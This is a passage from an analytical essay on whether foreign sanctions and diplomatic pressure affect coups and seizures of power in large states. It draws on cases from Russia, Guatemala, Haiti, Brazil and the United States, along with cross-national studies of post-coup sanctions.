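The strain has since shown in prices and the budget. Inflation was 8.2 per cent in September 2025, about twice the central bank's target (The Moscow Times, 2025). By the end of July 2026 the budget deficit had reached 2.8 per cent of annual output, almost double the target for the whole year, according to ABC News' *Russia's wartime economy faces long-term erosion from debt and military spending* (2026). The government's reserve fund was down to 1.6 per cent of output, and the state was paying up to 17 per cent interest on its bonds. Putin told the investors that the deficit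 would end the year at about 3 per cent and fall to 2 per cent in 2027 (Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech). Kolyandr (2026) observes in *Russia's economy is slowly rotting* that the finance ministry promises a shrinking deficit every autumn and that the promise fails every year. Still, Putin put total government debt at under 20 per cent of output, which is very low by international standards. Unlike the Soviet government of 1991, which had run out of lenders, Putin's can still borrow at home, though at high interest rates.

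### New buyers, and the cost to the old ones

China became Russia's largest supplier of imports, and China and India replaced the EU as the main buyers of its energy. By 2024 Russia was shipping over 90 per cent of its crude without Western shippers or insurers, largely in a "shadow fleet" of tankers outside the sanctioning countries' jurisdiction. The discount on Russian oil had shrunk from $30 a barrel to about $10. India was also free to refine Russian crude and sell the products anywhere, including to the countries imposing the sanctions.

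Gas was harder to redirect because it mostly travels by pipeline. Russia's pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by 127 billion cubic metres over about three years, while its sales to China rose by only 17 billion. Technology is a weak point too. According to Itskhoki and Ribakova, between 70 and 90 per cent of the components in Russian weapons still come from the countries imposing sanctions. They arrive through intermediaries, chiefly in China, at higher prices. Turkey, which makes no chips, became one of the main exporters of chips to Russia.

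Sanctions also hurt the economies of the countries that imposed them. In April 2022 the IMF cut its forecast for EU growth that year by 1.1 percentage points, mainly because of energy prices (Frontline, *IMF slashes global growth outlook amid Ukraine conflict*). The United States has been less willing to accept such harm since the war on Iran pushed up oil prices in 2026. In the spring it let buyers take Russian seaborne crude under a temporary waiver, which expired in June for the third time (The Moscow Times 2026, *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time*). In September President Donald Trump signed a law threatening tariffs of up to 100 per cent on the five largest importers of Russian oil or gas. He waived the tariffs on 16 October, days before they were due and weeks before the midterm elections (Singh and Ward 2026, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions,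 tariffs before they take effect*). China had meanwhile barred the enforcement of American sanctions on five of its refineries (Gnana and Fitzgerald 2026, *Russia's oil windfall outlasts the US's wartime waiver*).

Ukraine's drones have lately done damage to Russia's oil industry that the countries imposing sanctions were unwilling to do. Strikes on refineries and ports helped to cut Russian refining by 18 per cent, and the fall in oil shipments took about 0.7 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Charter'97's *Russia's Economy Is Beginning To Stall Due To Ukrainian Attacks* (2026).

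### How much damage is hidden

Economists disagree about how far to trust the official figures. Perrotta Berlin (2026), in *Sanctions Against Russia*, argues that the growth comes mostly from military spending, which adds to output without making Russians richer. She thinks true inflation may be about twice the official rate, because an able central bank probably wouldn't keep interest rates so high otherwise. If inflation is higher, the growth figures are too high. The government has hidden much of the war's cost by making banks lend to arms makers on easy terms. She estimates that counting that spending would raise the 2024 deficit to 6.2 per cent of output. If the borrowers default, the state will have to rescue the banks. A European intelligence report seen by Reuters in June 2026 warned of an "explosive" banking crisis.

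Galbraith, an American economist, takes nearly the opposite view. After the initial shock, he argues, sanctions on a large, resource-rich and technically capable economy work like trade protection and support for home industry, which the Russian government could not plausibly have adopted on its own. This probably explains some of the recovery, as Russian firms took over markets that foreign companies had left. It does not explain why weapons makers still need Western parts, or why trade costs doubled for exports and tripled for imports, as Perrotta Berlin reports.

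Itskhoki and Ribakova think that a complete energy cut-off in the first weeks could plausibly have caused a financial collapse, and that the gradual approach missed that chance. The economist Rory MacFarquhar (2024), replying to them, reads their own evidence as showing why the impact was always likely to be limited. Nobody can test the effect of a cut-off because EU members could not agree to try one. Poland and the Baltic states pressed for an immediate embargo on Russian energy in March 2022, but Germany and Hungary were among those opposed.

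The EU's claim that Russian oil and gas revenue has fallen by almost 80 per cent is hard to believe. Perrotta Berlin, who favours tougher sanctions, puts the loss at around $100 billion between 2022 and 2024, with several hundred billion dollars still coming in every year. Her case for hidden damage is strong, and the slowdown since 2025 supports it, but it is a forecast of long-run trouble. Russia has meanwhile paid for more than four years of war, at roughly $150 billion a year by Itskhoki and Ribakova's estimate. A government that could afford that could also afford to pay the soldiers and police who keep it in power.

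### Did the insiders split?

Sanctions on rich Russians were meant partly to make them press Putin to stop the war. Very few did. Anatoly Chubais, a Kremlin envoy who had run privatisation in the 1990s, resigned and left the country in March 2022. The banker Oleg Tinkov condemned the war on Instagram in April and soon sold his stake in the bank he had founded, by his account for a small fraction of its value. Ynet's *The carrot, stick and war* argues that the Kremlin's treatment of men like Tinkov frightened the rest into silence.

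According to Prokopenko's *A Year of War Has Left Russia's Elites Anchorless and Atomized* (2023), most senior officials and businessmen had no enthusiasm for the war but would not speak against it. She partly blames the design of the sanctions. Nobody had told the people on the lists how to get off them, so they had "no choice but to hunker down in Russia". Guatemala's exporters in 1993 could save their American trade by dropping Serrano, but a Russian metals magnate who denounced Putin would have lost his factories at home and stayed on the list. Britain did remove Tinkov from its list, but not until July 2023, fifteen months after his post condemning the war.

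Many tycoons who had gone abroad began returning to Russia in April and May 2022, according to an article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia. Their Western assets had turned out to be the smaller part of their wealth and rarely produced a steady income, while rivals at home were competing for state contracts. The article concludes that Putin "nationalised the elites" more successfully in twelve months than in the previous eleven years. The Polish analyst Iwona Wisniewska likewise found in *'The silence of the lambs'. Russian big business in wartime* (2023) that billionaires kept quiet to protect themselves, and that the Kremlin let them profit from the war while taxing them more heavily.

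Vagit Alekperov, the founder of the oil company Lukoil, struck a typical bargain, according to the analysis site Russia.Post. He supported the war and handed his core energy assets to a state corporation to manage. In return, he kept a say in Lukoil's strategy, and the state oil company Rosneft promised to suspend its attempts to take over Lukoil for two years. The Kremlin also had new property to give away. A businessman close to the Chechen leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, received a factory in the captured city of Mariupol and parts of the Russian businesses that Starbucks and the German retailer OBI had left behind.

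Firm-level research supports the same conclusion. Itskhoki and Ribakova cite a 2023 study by Dzhamilya Nigmatulina, who found that the Russian companies sanctioned after 2014 later expanded because the state shifted resources to them. The evidence on individuals is weaker, since it comes from public behaviour and from conversations with people who could be imprisoned for speaking candidly. It cannot show how many of those who stay silent would desert Putin if he seemed likely to lose.

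### The Wagner mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin had made a fortune from state contracts and ran Wagner, a mercenary force that had done some of the bloodiest fighting in Ukraine. The defence ministry ordered such units to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023, which would have ended his independence. On the night of 23 June he sent his men from Ukraine into Russia. By morning they held the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column was driving towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way.

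Putin called the mutiny a stab in the back and compared it to the blow Russia suffered in 1917. That evening, with the column about 200 kilometres from the capital, Prigozhin turned it round under a deal brokered by the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko. The authorities dropped the charges, and Prigozhin was to move to Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

It is doubtful whether the mutiny was an attempted coup. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, not the president. Wagner was nominally private, though Putin said days after the mutiny that the state had fully funded it.

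Sanctions did not cause the mutiny. Western governments had sanctioned Prigozhin years earlier, and his grievance was with the defence ministry. No minister, governor or serving commander publicly joined him, but few troops tried to stop him. Most insiders seem to have waited to see who would win.

American intelligence picked up signs of the plan days before the mutiny, according to American press reports at the time, and officials briefed senior members of Congress. Nobody warned Putin, although George H. W. Bush had warned Gorbachev in 1991. Once the column was moving, President Joe Biden spoke to the leaders of Britain, France and Germany. He said on 26 June that they had agreed to give Putin no excuse to blame the West or NATO, and that the mutiny was "part of a struggle within the Russian system". The American ambassador, Lynne Tracy, told Russian officials the same and, according to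 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, also said she hoped Russia's nuclear weapons would be safe. The head of the CIA, William Burns, later telephoned his Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin, to repeat that Washington had played no part.

China called the mutiny Russia's internal affair and said it supported Russia in keeping the country stable. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan phoned Putin and offered to help settle it peacefully. On 27 June the United States imposed new sanctions on companies tied to Wagner's gold trade in Africa, but officials said the timing had nothing to do with the mutiny.

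Western governments had sound reasons to stay out of the mutiny. Putin had long accused them of plotting to overthrow him, and any sign of support for Prigozhin would have let him repeat the accusation. They also had no reason to prefer Prigozhin, a brutal commander who might have fought the war harder and would have had a nuclear arsenal within reach. The mutiny ended within a day, too quickly for any sanction to work, and Washington had already used most of the sanctions it was willing to use.

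### A government at war and a government of usurpers

Putin's government withstood the shock of 2022, but a coup government in Moscow might not have, because it would have lacked the advantages of an established one. When the bank run came in March 2022, the central bank, the ministries and the state banks all took orders from a president whose authority none of them questioned. After a coup they might have to choose between two presidents, as the central bank did in 1993. Financial sanctions also hurt most in the first weeks, when usurpers are weakest. And Putin had eight years to prepare, while plotters can hardly build up reserves without giving themselves away.

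A coup in Russia might never have led to sanctions this heavy. The invasion frightened Europe into acting together, and a coup that left Russia's neighbours alone would probably have frightened it much less. Even with a war on its border, the EU took nine months to stop buying Russia's seaborne crude.

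## What separates the cases: dependence, substitutes and the senders' own stakes

Guatemala's president lost office a week after he closed congress in 1993, partly because of foreign penalties. The Bolsheviks stayed in power through sixteen years of American non-recognition, Yeltsin faced no penalty, and Putin's government has paid for a long war under very heavy sanctions. Dependence explains part of the difference, since Guatemala relied on the United States far more than Russia ever did. But Haiti relied on it at least as much, and its officers held out for three years. Much also depended on whether the target could find other buyers and lenders, and on what the senders themselves stood to lose.

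### Measuring leverage

The political scientists Levitsky and Way (2005), in *International Linkage and Democratization*, define leverage as a government's vulnerability to outside pressure. They separate it from linkage, the density of a country's ties to the United States, the European Union and the institutions that Western states lead. An appendix to their 2010 book *Competitive Authoritarianism*, *Measuring Leverage*, turns the idea into a checklist. Outsiders have low leverage over a country that meets any one of these conditions:

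- its GDP was above $100 billion in 1995;
- it produced more than a million barrels of crude oil a day in 1995;
- it had nuclear weapons, or the capacity to use them, between 1990 and 1995.

Leverage over a country is medium if the country has a mid-sized economy or oil industry, matters to a major Western security concern, or depends partly on aid from a rival power. It is high over all remaining countries. The table applies the three conditions for low leverage to each case as it stood at the time.

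| Case | GDP over $100 billion | Over 1 million barrels a day | Nuclear weapons | Leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Russia, 1917 | No reliable figure | No | Not yet invented | Unclear | Bolsheviks stayed in power |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Coup collapsed in three days, mostly for domestic reasons |
| Haiti, 1991–94 | No | No | No | High | Officers left after three years, with an invasion force on its way |
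| Guatemala, 1993 | No | No | No | High | Serrano fell in a week |
| Russia, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | No penalty, and Yeltsin stayed |
| Russia, since 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Heavy sanctions, and Putin stayed |
| Brazil, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Low | No coup, after American warnings |

The checklist correctly puts Guatemala and Russia at opposite ends. It works less well for the Soviet Union in 1991, which met all three conditions while it was running out of money to buy grain. It also leaves out who inside the country suffers, which was the difference between Haiti and Guatemala. Levitsky and Way concluded in 2005 that leverage alone had rarely been enough to turn an autocracy into a democracy, and that linkage had contributed more consistently. Guatemala's exporters, who had customers in the United States, are a good example of linkage. Haiti's officers, who lived off the state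 and smuggling, had much less linkage.

### Why size matters

Suppose two countries trade goods worth T a year, counting both directions, and one of them cuts off all of it. Each side loses whatever benefit it got from the trade, which is some fraction k of T. Assume for now that k is the same on both sides. The sender then loses k × T divided by its own GDP, and the target loses k × T divided by its GDP. The target's loss relative to the sender's is:

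(k × T ÷ target's GDP) ÷ (k × T ÷ sender's GDP) = sender's GDP ÷ target's GDP

k and T cancel, so the smaller economy suffers more, in proportion to the difference in size, however much the two countries trade. Here is the calculation for two pairs of countries, in rounded figures.

| | United States against Guatemala, 1993 | European Union against United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's GDP | $6.9 trillion | $21 trillion |
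| Target's GDP | $11.4 billion | $31 trillion |
| Two-way trade | $2.5 billion (goods) | $1.9 trillion (goods and services) |
| Trade as a share of target's GDP | 22% | 6% |
| Trade as a share of sender's GDP | 0.04% | 9% |
| Target's relative pain | about 600 | about 0.7 |

If a tenth of the value of trade were pure benefit, a complete break in trade between the United States and Guatemala would have cost Guatemala about 2.2 per cent of a year's income and the United States about 0.004 per cent, too little for American voters to notice. If the European Union broke off all trade with the United States, Americans would lose about 0.6 per cent and Europeans about 0.9 per cent, so the Europeans would lose one and a half times as much as their target, relative to income.

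Smaller states can make up some of the difference by acting together, because the numerator then becomes their combined GDP. They also punish larger states more often than the formula might suggest. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, reports that 21 per cent of sanctions come from senders whose combined resources are smaller than the target's. Leaders may do this to look resolute at home, whatever the consequences. Mertens argues that such senders face a higher risk of retaliation, which they can reduce by first getting an international organisation to endorse the sanctions. An endorsement suggests that more states may join in and makes retaliation harder to justify. However, the Security Council can't endorse sanctions against its own permanent members, so senders targeting one of them would need the backing of another body.

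The formula does badly on Russia since 2022. The United States and the European Union together had more than twenty times Russia's GDP, yet the Russian economy shrank only slightly in the first year.

### Goods without substitutes, and rival buyers

One reason is that k is rarely the same on both sides, so the ratio of the two economies has to be multiplied by the ratio of the target's k to the sender's. The sender's k was low in Guatemala's case because American shops could buy coffee from Colombia if Guatemala's stopped arriving, while a Guatemalan clothing factory with duty-free access to the United States had no comparable market to switch to. In 2022 the Europeans' k was high because Russian gas came through pipelines and could not be replaced quickly. Mertens notes that control of a few key "chokepoints" in the world economy can give a country power over particular partners that its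 overall size would not predict. That probably explains why oil production is on Levitsky and Way's checklist.

The formula also assumes that lost trade disappears, but trade often moves to other buyers. A target that can redirect its exports at a discount loses only the discount and the extra freight. Russia sold oil to India and China on those terms after 2022, and the Soviet Union sold grain and timber to Britain and Germany in the 1920s.

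Even very poor countries can now withstand sanctions if a rival of the sender is willing to help. *Aid sanctions and constitutional order* (Lendzoumbou, 2025) covers 35 military coups in 19 states of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2023. The United States imposed aid sanctions in 83 per cent of cases and France in 40 per cent. The sanctions worked best when domestic opponents and neighbouring states also put pressure on the new rulers, and those rulers had few other allies. They failed when the rulers could obtain Russian military backing and Chinese business, or play donors off against each other. A great power would be a more attractive partner than Mali or Niger because it has more to offer countries that break with the sanctions.

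Mertens points out that suspending aid costs the target money but saves the sender money, so the sender's k is negative. This makes suspending aid the easiest penalty to impose, and most coups since 1990 have taken place in countries that receive aid. Russia was borrowing from Western governments in 1991 and 1993, but a government in Washington or Beijing would have no aid to lose. Any serious economic penalty against the United States or China would cost the sender something.

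### Whom governments punish

Several studies have tested parts of this pattern across many countries. *Are All Dictators Equal?* (von Soest and Wahman 2013) is the most direct test of who gets punished. It covers all American and European Union sanctions in force between 1990 and 2010 that aimed to improve democracy or human rights in an authoritarian state. Of about 2,080 country-years (one country in one year), the United States had such sanctions in force in 267 and the European Union in 167. The paper estimates how each feature of a country changed the odds of sanctions, allowing for how undemocratic the country was and whether it was already under sanctions.

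Poorer countries and those with high inflation were more likely to face American sanctions. The European Union responded more to countries with mass protests. Both senders more often punished governments that belonged to many of the same international organisations as they did. Going from the fewest shared memberships to the most raised the yearly chance of American sanctions by almost 10 percentage points, while going from the lowest income per head to the highest lowered it by 2.3 points.

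Their evidence on the size of the whole economy, which matters most for great powers, is weak. Larger economies faced fewer American sanctions under one definition of an authoritarian state, but under the main definition the effect was too uncertain to rely on. Oil output made no measurable difference. These results count only mildly against the checklist, because very few countries in the sample were large.

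In the published version of the study, *Not all dictators are equal* (2015), von Soest and Wahman found that coups were the events most likely to bring sanctions. After less dramatic events, such as a disputed election, senders were more selective. They more readily punished countries that were poor, less integrated into the world economy or out of step with Western foreign policy. GIGA's *Not All Dictators Are Equal* (2015), a summary by von Soest's research institute, names Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Qatar as states that Western governments seldom punish because of their economic and political ties. Senders would presumably be similarly selective about a leader who seizes power gradually, with some legal cover.

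Shannon, Thyne and colleagues (2015), in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, seem at first to contradict this. They counted the signals that states and international organisations sent to countries that had coups between 1950 and 2011. Coups in wealthy states and in democracies drew more signals, but coups in countries that traded heavily or had a lot of oil did not necessarily do so. They infer that principle drives reactions more than material interest does.

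A count of the signals foreign governments send after a coup measures how much attention the coup gets, which can differ from how severely they punish it. Condemning a coup in a rich country takes a foreign ministry little work and costs the new rulers no money. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 received a great many signals within three days, but the penalties behind them were small and brief. Governments can easily talk most about wealthy states and still impose their heaviest penalties on poor ones.

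### What penalties achieve after a coup

Aya and Tucker (2026) studied 308 coups and coup attempts between 1970 and 2023 in *Political Fragility*, an IMF working paper. Countries faced a new type of sanction in 19 per cent of coup years, compared with 6 per cent of other years. In coup years without financial sanctions, economic growth was 1.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. With financial sanctions, it was 4.3 points lower. Some of that gap may arise because governments save sanctions for the most violent coups, which would have done more damage anyway. Still, a loss of 4.3 points is large for a poor country, and bigger than Russia's in 2022.

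Goemans and Marinov found that competitive elections followed within five years after 25 per cent of successful coups up to 1990 and 74 per cent of later ones. They explain this rise with a model in which a plotter first decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability α. If it succeeds, he can call elections, which produce policies worth t to him, or try to stay in office, which succeeds with probability β and is worth 1 to him if it does. He tries to stay if β is greater than t.

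Foreign pressure acts mainly on β, in their view, because a coup is usually over before outsiders can affect α. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, β is 0.6 and t is 0.4. The plotter would try to stay in power, and the coup's expected value to him is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the threat of losing aid cuts β to 0.3, he would call elections instead, and the expected value falls to 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A plotter whose present position is worth 0.25 would therefore attempt the coup without the threat but not with it.

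The data on aid fit the model. Between 1991 and 2001, the yearly chance of a competitive election after a coup was 12 per cent in countries that depended little on Western aid and 30 per cent in those that depended on it heavily. Before 1991 aid made no difference, since Western governments were not yet making it conditional on elections. The contrast is a little exaggerated, because Goemans and Marinov defined "little" as two standard deviations below the average, which on their own summary figures would be a negative amount of aid. The direction of the result is still believable, and they also found that aid fell by about 20 per cent after coups in the later period.

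Elections are a limited victory for outside pressure, because a coup leader can use them to stay in power. Niger got almost half its budget from France. After a coup there in January 1996, the European Union suspended all but humanitarian aid. The coup leader, Colonel Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, held an election that July, but von Soest and Wahman note that he broke a promise not to stand in it and became president.

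Trade can have a similar effect without any government imposing a penalty. Chacha and Powell (2017), in *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, studied more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010. Countries that depended more on trade, and on contracts between strangers such as bank deposits, were more likely to become democratic afterwards. They argue that soldiers manage complicated economies poorly and investors know it, so coup leaders step aside to restore confidence. Their example is Ivory Coast, which had a coup in December 1999 and whose income per head fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000. This is one of the few findings that might give some hope in a large, rich country, because investors could sell its currency without waiting for the EU to vote on sanctions.

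Researchers disagree about the effects of condemnation. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, found that foreign reactions strongly affect how long coup leaders last, especially reactions from strong states. If the coup happens in the strongest state, that source of pressure is missing. Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that condemned leaders tend to become more authoritarian to survive, while those whom democracies support have a reason to hold elections. Yeltsin did hold the elections he had promised Clinton. Both findings could be true if condemnation makes rulers more authoritarian and also shortens their time in office.

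### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons matter mainly because they rule out invasion, the threat that finally made Haiti's coup leaders give up power. They barely change the economic damage from an embargo, but if rulers with nuclear weapons can withstand sanctions, they don't have to fear an invasion next.

Nuclear weapons also make successful sanctions dangerous for the sender, because sanctions are supposed to weaken a government's hold on its officials and soldiers, some of whom guard warheads. The US government worried about this in 1993 and again during the Wagner mutiny. A nuclear state is also usually party to agreements that other governments want to keep, such as the START treaty in 1991.

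Pakistan was poor, with an income of about $500 a head, and should have been easy to pressure. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew its elected prime minister on 12 October 1999. Three days later the Clinton administration invoked the law that cuts off aid after a coup, but it did little more. It had less left to withhold because it had already imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear tests the year before. According to von Soest and Wahman, it also feared that harsher measures would make a strategic partner collapse. Old ties between the two armies and Musharraf's popularity at home also mattered, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons don't fully explain the mild response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush suspended the nuclear sanctions within two weeks, but the coup restrictions remained.

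Nuclear states can still face economic penalties, as North Korea has for years and Russia has since 2022. But Putin's control of his arsenal was not in doubt when the West froze Russia's reserves. In a coup, it may be unclear for days who commands the weapons, and sanctions would do most to divide the new rulers' supporters during those same days.

### Brazil, 2022 to 2026

Brazil shows that outside governments can have influence even where they have little leverage. Its economy was worth nearly $2 trillion in 2022, roughly the size of Russia's, and it pumped about three million barrels of oil a day. President Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, was running for re-election and telling voters that the electronic voting machines were unreliable. Many Brazilians feared he would refuse to leave office if he lost.

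The Biden administration began pressing Brazil's armed forces as early as 2021, according to *How U.S. Pressure Helped Save Brazil’s Democracy* (2024). American senators publicly warned against rejecting the election result, and officials privately told Brazilians that a break with democracy would isolate the country. Bolsonaro's vice president, the retired general Hamilton Mourão, told Thomas Shannon, a former American ambassador, over a private lunch in New York that he was concerned about anti-democratic currents in the armed forces. Luís Roberto Barroso, a Supreme Court judge who had headed the electoral court, asked the American chargé d'affaires at least three times for public statements supporting the voting system. Silva's *How U.S. Influence Backfired in Brazil* quotes him as saying that the statements probably had some effect, because Brazilian officers "do not like to quarrel with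 the United States", which trains and equips them.

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva narrowly won the election on 30 October 2022. Bolsonaro then explored ways to stay in office, but the commanders of the army and the air force would not back him. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula's inauguration, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court, but no army unit joined them.

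It is uncertain how much of this the Americans achieved. The commanders had good domestic reasons to refuse, starting with the election result, and much of the evidence comes from people who ran the campaign or had asked for it. *The not-so-discreet US campaign to pressure Brazil's foreign policy* (Marin 2023) argues that the press coverage itself served Washington's interest in influencing Lula's diplomacy. Even so, this is probably the best example of a foreign warning reaching the right insiders in a large country. The warning came well before the decision and was aimed at officers who valued American training and equipment, whatever the relative size of the two economies. They only had to do nothing to comply, and Washington gave up very little by warning them.

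President Trump used much stronger measures for the opposite purpose. In July 2025 he demanded an end to Bolsonaro's trial for plotting a coup and announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, with many exemptions. His administration also imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge leading the case. The court convicted Bolsonaro in September and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. In November Trump removed the extra tariff from coffee and beef, which had become expensive in American shops, and in December his administration lifted the sanctions on Moraes.

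The United States had an advantage of about thirteen to one under the size formula, but sales to the United States make up only about 2 per cent of Brazil's GDP, and China buys far more. The demand was also much harder to meet than a demand that officers stay out of a coup. An officer can decline to join a coup without losing anything he is entitled to, but judges who dropped a case on a foreign president's orders would have destroyed their own court's authority.

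Washington tried pressure again in 2026. *Trade Pressure and Political Intervention Converge in U.S.-Brazil Relations* (Sánchez-Garzoli and de Souza Martins, 2026) describes a new 25 per cent tariff in mid-July, ostensibly over unfair trade, and another of 12.5 per cent later that month over forced labour. The United States also gave permanent residency to Bolsonaro's son Eduardo, whom a Brazilian court had convicted over his lobbying for sanctions on Moraes. Brazil refused visas to two State Department officials who wanted to discuss "electoral integrity" and meet another son, Flávio, a presidential candidate. In a July poll, 42 per cent of Brazilians said that Trump's endorsement would hurt a candidate, and most wanted closer trade with China.

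Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro in the run-off on 25 October by 51.79 per cent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio had led the first round by about two points, so American pressure did not destroy his candidacy, though its effect on the vote is unknown. He has refused to concede, and PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that he asked for the result to be annulled after a late decision to extend voting by two hours caused chaos at some polling places. This time Brazil's officers have no comparable reason to expect a warning from Washington.

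### How few cases there are

The pattern for great powers rests on only three seizures or attempted seizures of power, all in Russia, in 1917, 1991 and 1993. Outside pressure did not clearly decide any of them. But even if pressure worked half the time, there would be a one-in-eight chance of it failing in all three cases, so they can't rule out that it does. In 1993 nobody even tried to apply it. The cases also share the same geography and much of the same political history.

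Coup attempts in other strong states of the last century add only a little evidence. Japanese officers tried to seize Tokyo in 1936, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over in 1944, and French generals rebelled in Algiers in 1961. Each attempt failed within days, before foreign penalties could have had any effect.

The large studies can't fill the gap because they cover a different sort of country. The countries with coups in Goemans and Marinov's data had an average income of $1,404 a head, compared with $5,235 for all countries in the data. Applying these studies' results to the United States or China means extrapolating far beyond the data. Aya and Tucker also take their coups from Powell and Thyne's list, which leaves out self-coups, and Goemans and Marinov start from changes of leader, so neither study's results cover cases like Serrano's or Yeltsin's.

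## The United States: what allies and rivals could do

Outsiders have little leverage over the United States by every measure on Levitsky and Way's checklist. They have had one occasion to respond to an attempt to overturn an American election. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the Capitol and halted Congress's certification of Joe Biden's victory for several hours.

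### Condemnation without penalties

Most allies had recognised Biden's victory two months earlier. The leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Canada congratulated him on 7 November 2020, the day the American networks called the election, although Trump was disputing the result. Russia, Brazil and Mexico waited until the Electoral College had voted in mid-December.

The day after the attack on the US Capitol, German Chancellor Angela Merkel said she was "furious and saddened" and that Trump shared the blame. Britain's Boris Johnson called the scenes a "disgrace" (DW, *World leaders express shock over US Capitol violence*, 2021). NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, wrote that the election result "must be respected", which Vandiver described as the kind of rebuke NATO normally keeps for adversaries and failed states (*‘Shocking scenes’: NATO chief voices alarm as rioters storm the US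 Capitol*, 2021). Turkey urged all parties in the United States to show "moderation and common sense" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *World leaders are appalled by storming of U.S. Capitol*, 2021). The UN's human rights chief called on American leaders, including the president, to disavow "false and dangerous narratives" (UN Geneva, 2021). Zimbabwe's president, whose country was under American sanctions, said the attack showed that Washington had no moral right to punish other nations in the name of democracy.

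No government imposed sanctions after these statements, and the Organization of American States did not suspend the United States. There was little left to penalise, since Congress finished certifying the result before dawn the next day and Biden took office two weeks later. The foreign penalties that followed came from private organisations and fell on Trump's businesses. Deutsche Bank, his main lender, reportedly decided to stop doing business with him. The R&A, which runs golf's Open Championship, said it would not hold the event at his Turnberry course in Scotland. In July 2025, with Trump back in office, the president of the European Commission met him at Turnberry and accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most EU exports.

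### Whether 6 January was a coup attempt

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which keeps the largest register of coups, first classified the attack as an attempted "dissident coup", meaning one by a small group of discontents. The center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) added the label "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup, because later investigations had produced credible evidence that Trump himself tried to displace the authority of Congress. The center's definition of a coup covers any organised, illegal effort to displace the authority of a branch of government, even if the perpetrators hold no office or the target is not the president.

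The events of 6 January may not count as a coup attempt under other definitions. Powell and Thyne require an attempt to unseat the sitting executive, who at the time was Trump. The Cline Center accepts that some researchers call an attack a coup only if the perpetrators hold government posts, and that they would call an attack by outsiders an insurgency or civil conflict. The label also depends on what Trump intended and whether he broke the law. The Senate acquitted him in February 2021, and after he won the 2024 election, federal prosecutors dropped their case over his attempt to overturn the 2020 result, so no jury ruled on the charges. Although no military unit took part, anyone who thinks Trump's pressure on Congress was illegal has good reason to call it an attempted self-coup.

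### General Milley's calls

China's main concern in those months was that Trump might start a war. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. A book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that Milley acted out of fear of what Trump might do and assured Li that the United States would not attack. Trump said Milley should be tried for treason if he had promised to warn Li of an attack (OPB's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict*, 2021).

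Milley told the Senate that he had coordinated both calls to Li, his Chinese counterpart, with the defence secretary's staff, according to Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021). The timeline he sent Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, records that Chinese scholars and officials had worried since August that Washington would provoke a conflict to help Trump win the election. Defence Secretary Mark Esper told Milley on 22 October to contact Li. The Chinese side asked for the second call on 31 December. On 4 January, two days before the attack on the Capitol, the Pentagon confirmed that the call would take place on 8 January.

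Milley had an incentive to present his calls with his Chinese counterpart as routine, but false dates would have been easy to disprove. The timing of the calls shows that China, a rival nuclear power, wanted reassurance during a disputed American succession. Washington likewise sought reassurance about Russia's weapons during the Wagner mutiny, and neither China nor the United States tried to affect who won.

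### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and pardoned nearly everyone convicted over the Capitol attack. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) argue that the United States became a competitive authoritarian state that year. In such a state, parties still compete in real elections, but the government routinely abuses its power to punish critics and tilt the contest. They cite investigations of Trump's opponents, loyalists installed at the Justice Department and the FBI, and soldiers sent into cities against the wishes of local leaders. They also consider most of his main initiatives illegal, including the sweeping tariffs he imposed without Congress. But they argue that the change is reversible, because American courts, state governments, armed forces and private wealth are much stronger than those of Hungary or Turkey.

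The main rating organisations disagree about the size of the decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the index of V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that surveys thousands of country experts. The American score fell by 24 per cent in a year, to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. V-Dem downgraded it from a liberal democracy to an electoral one. Most of the decline was in Congress's oversight of the president, while the courts' score fell much less. V-Dem assesses elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relied on the 2024 vote. The report called the 2026 midterms decisive.

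Freedom House, a research group in Washington, recorded a much smaller change. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) still rates the United States "Free", at 81 out of 100, 3 points lower than a year earlier and its lowest score since the scale began in 2002. It had lost 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties.

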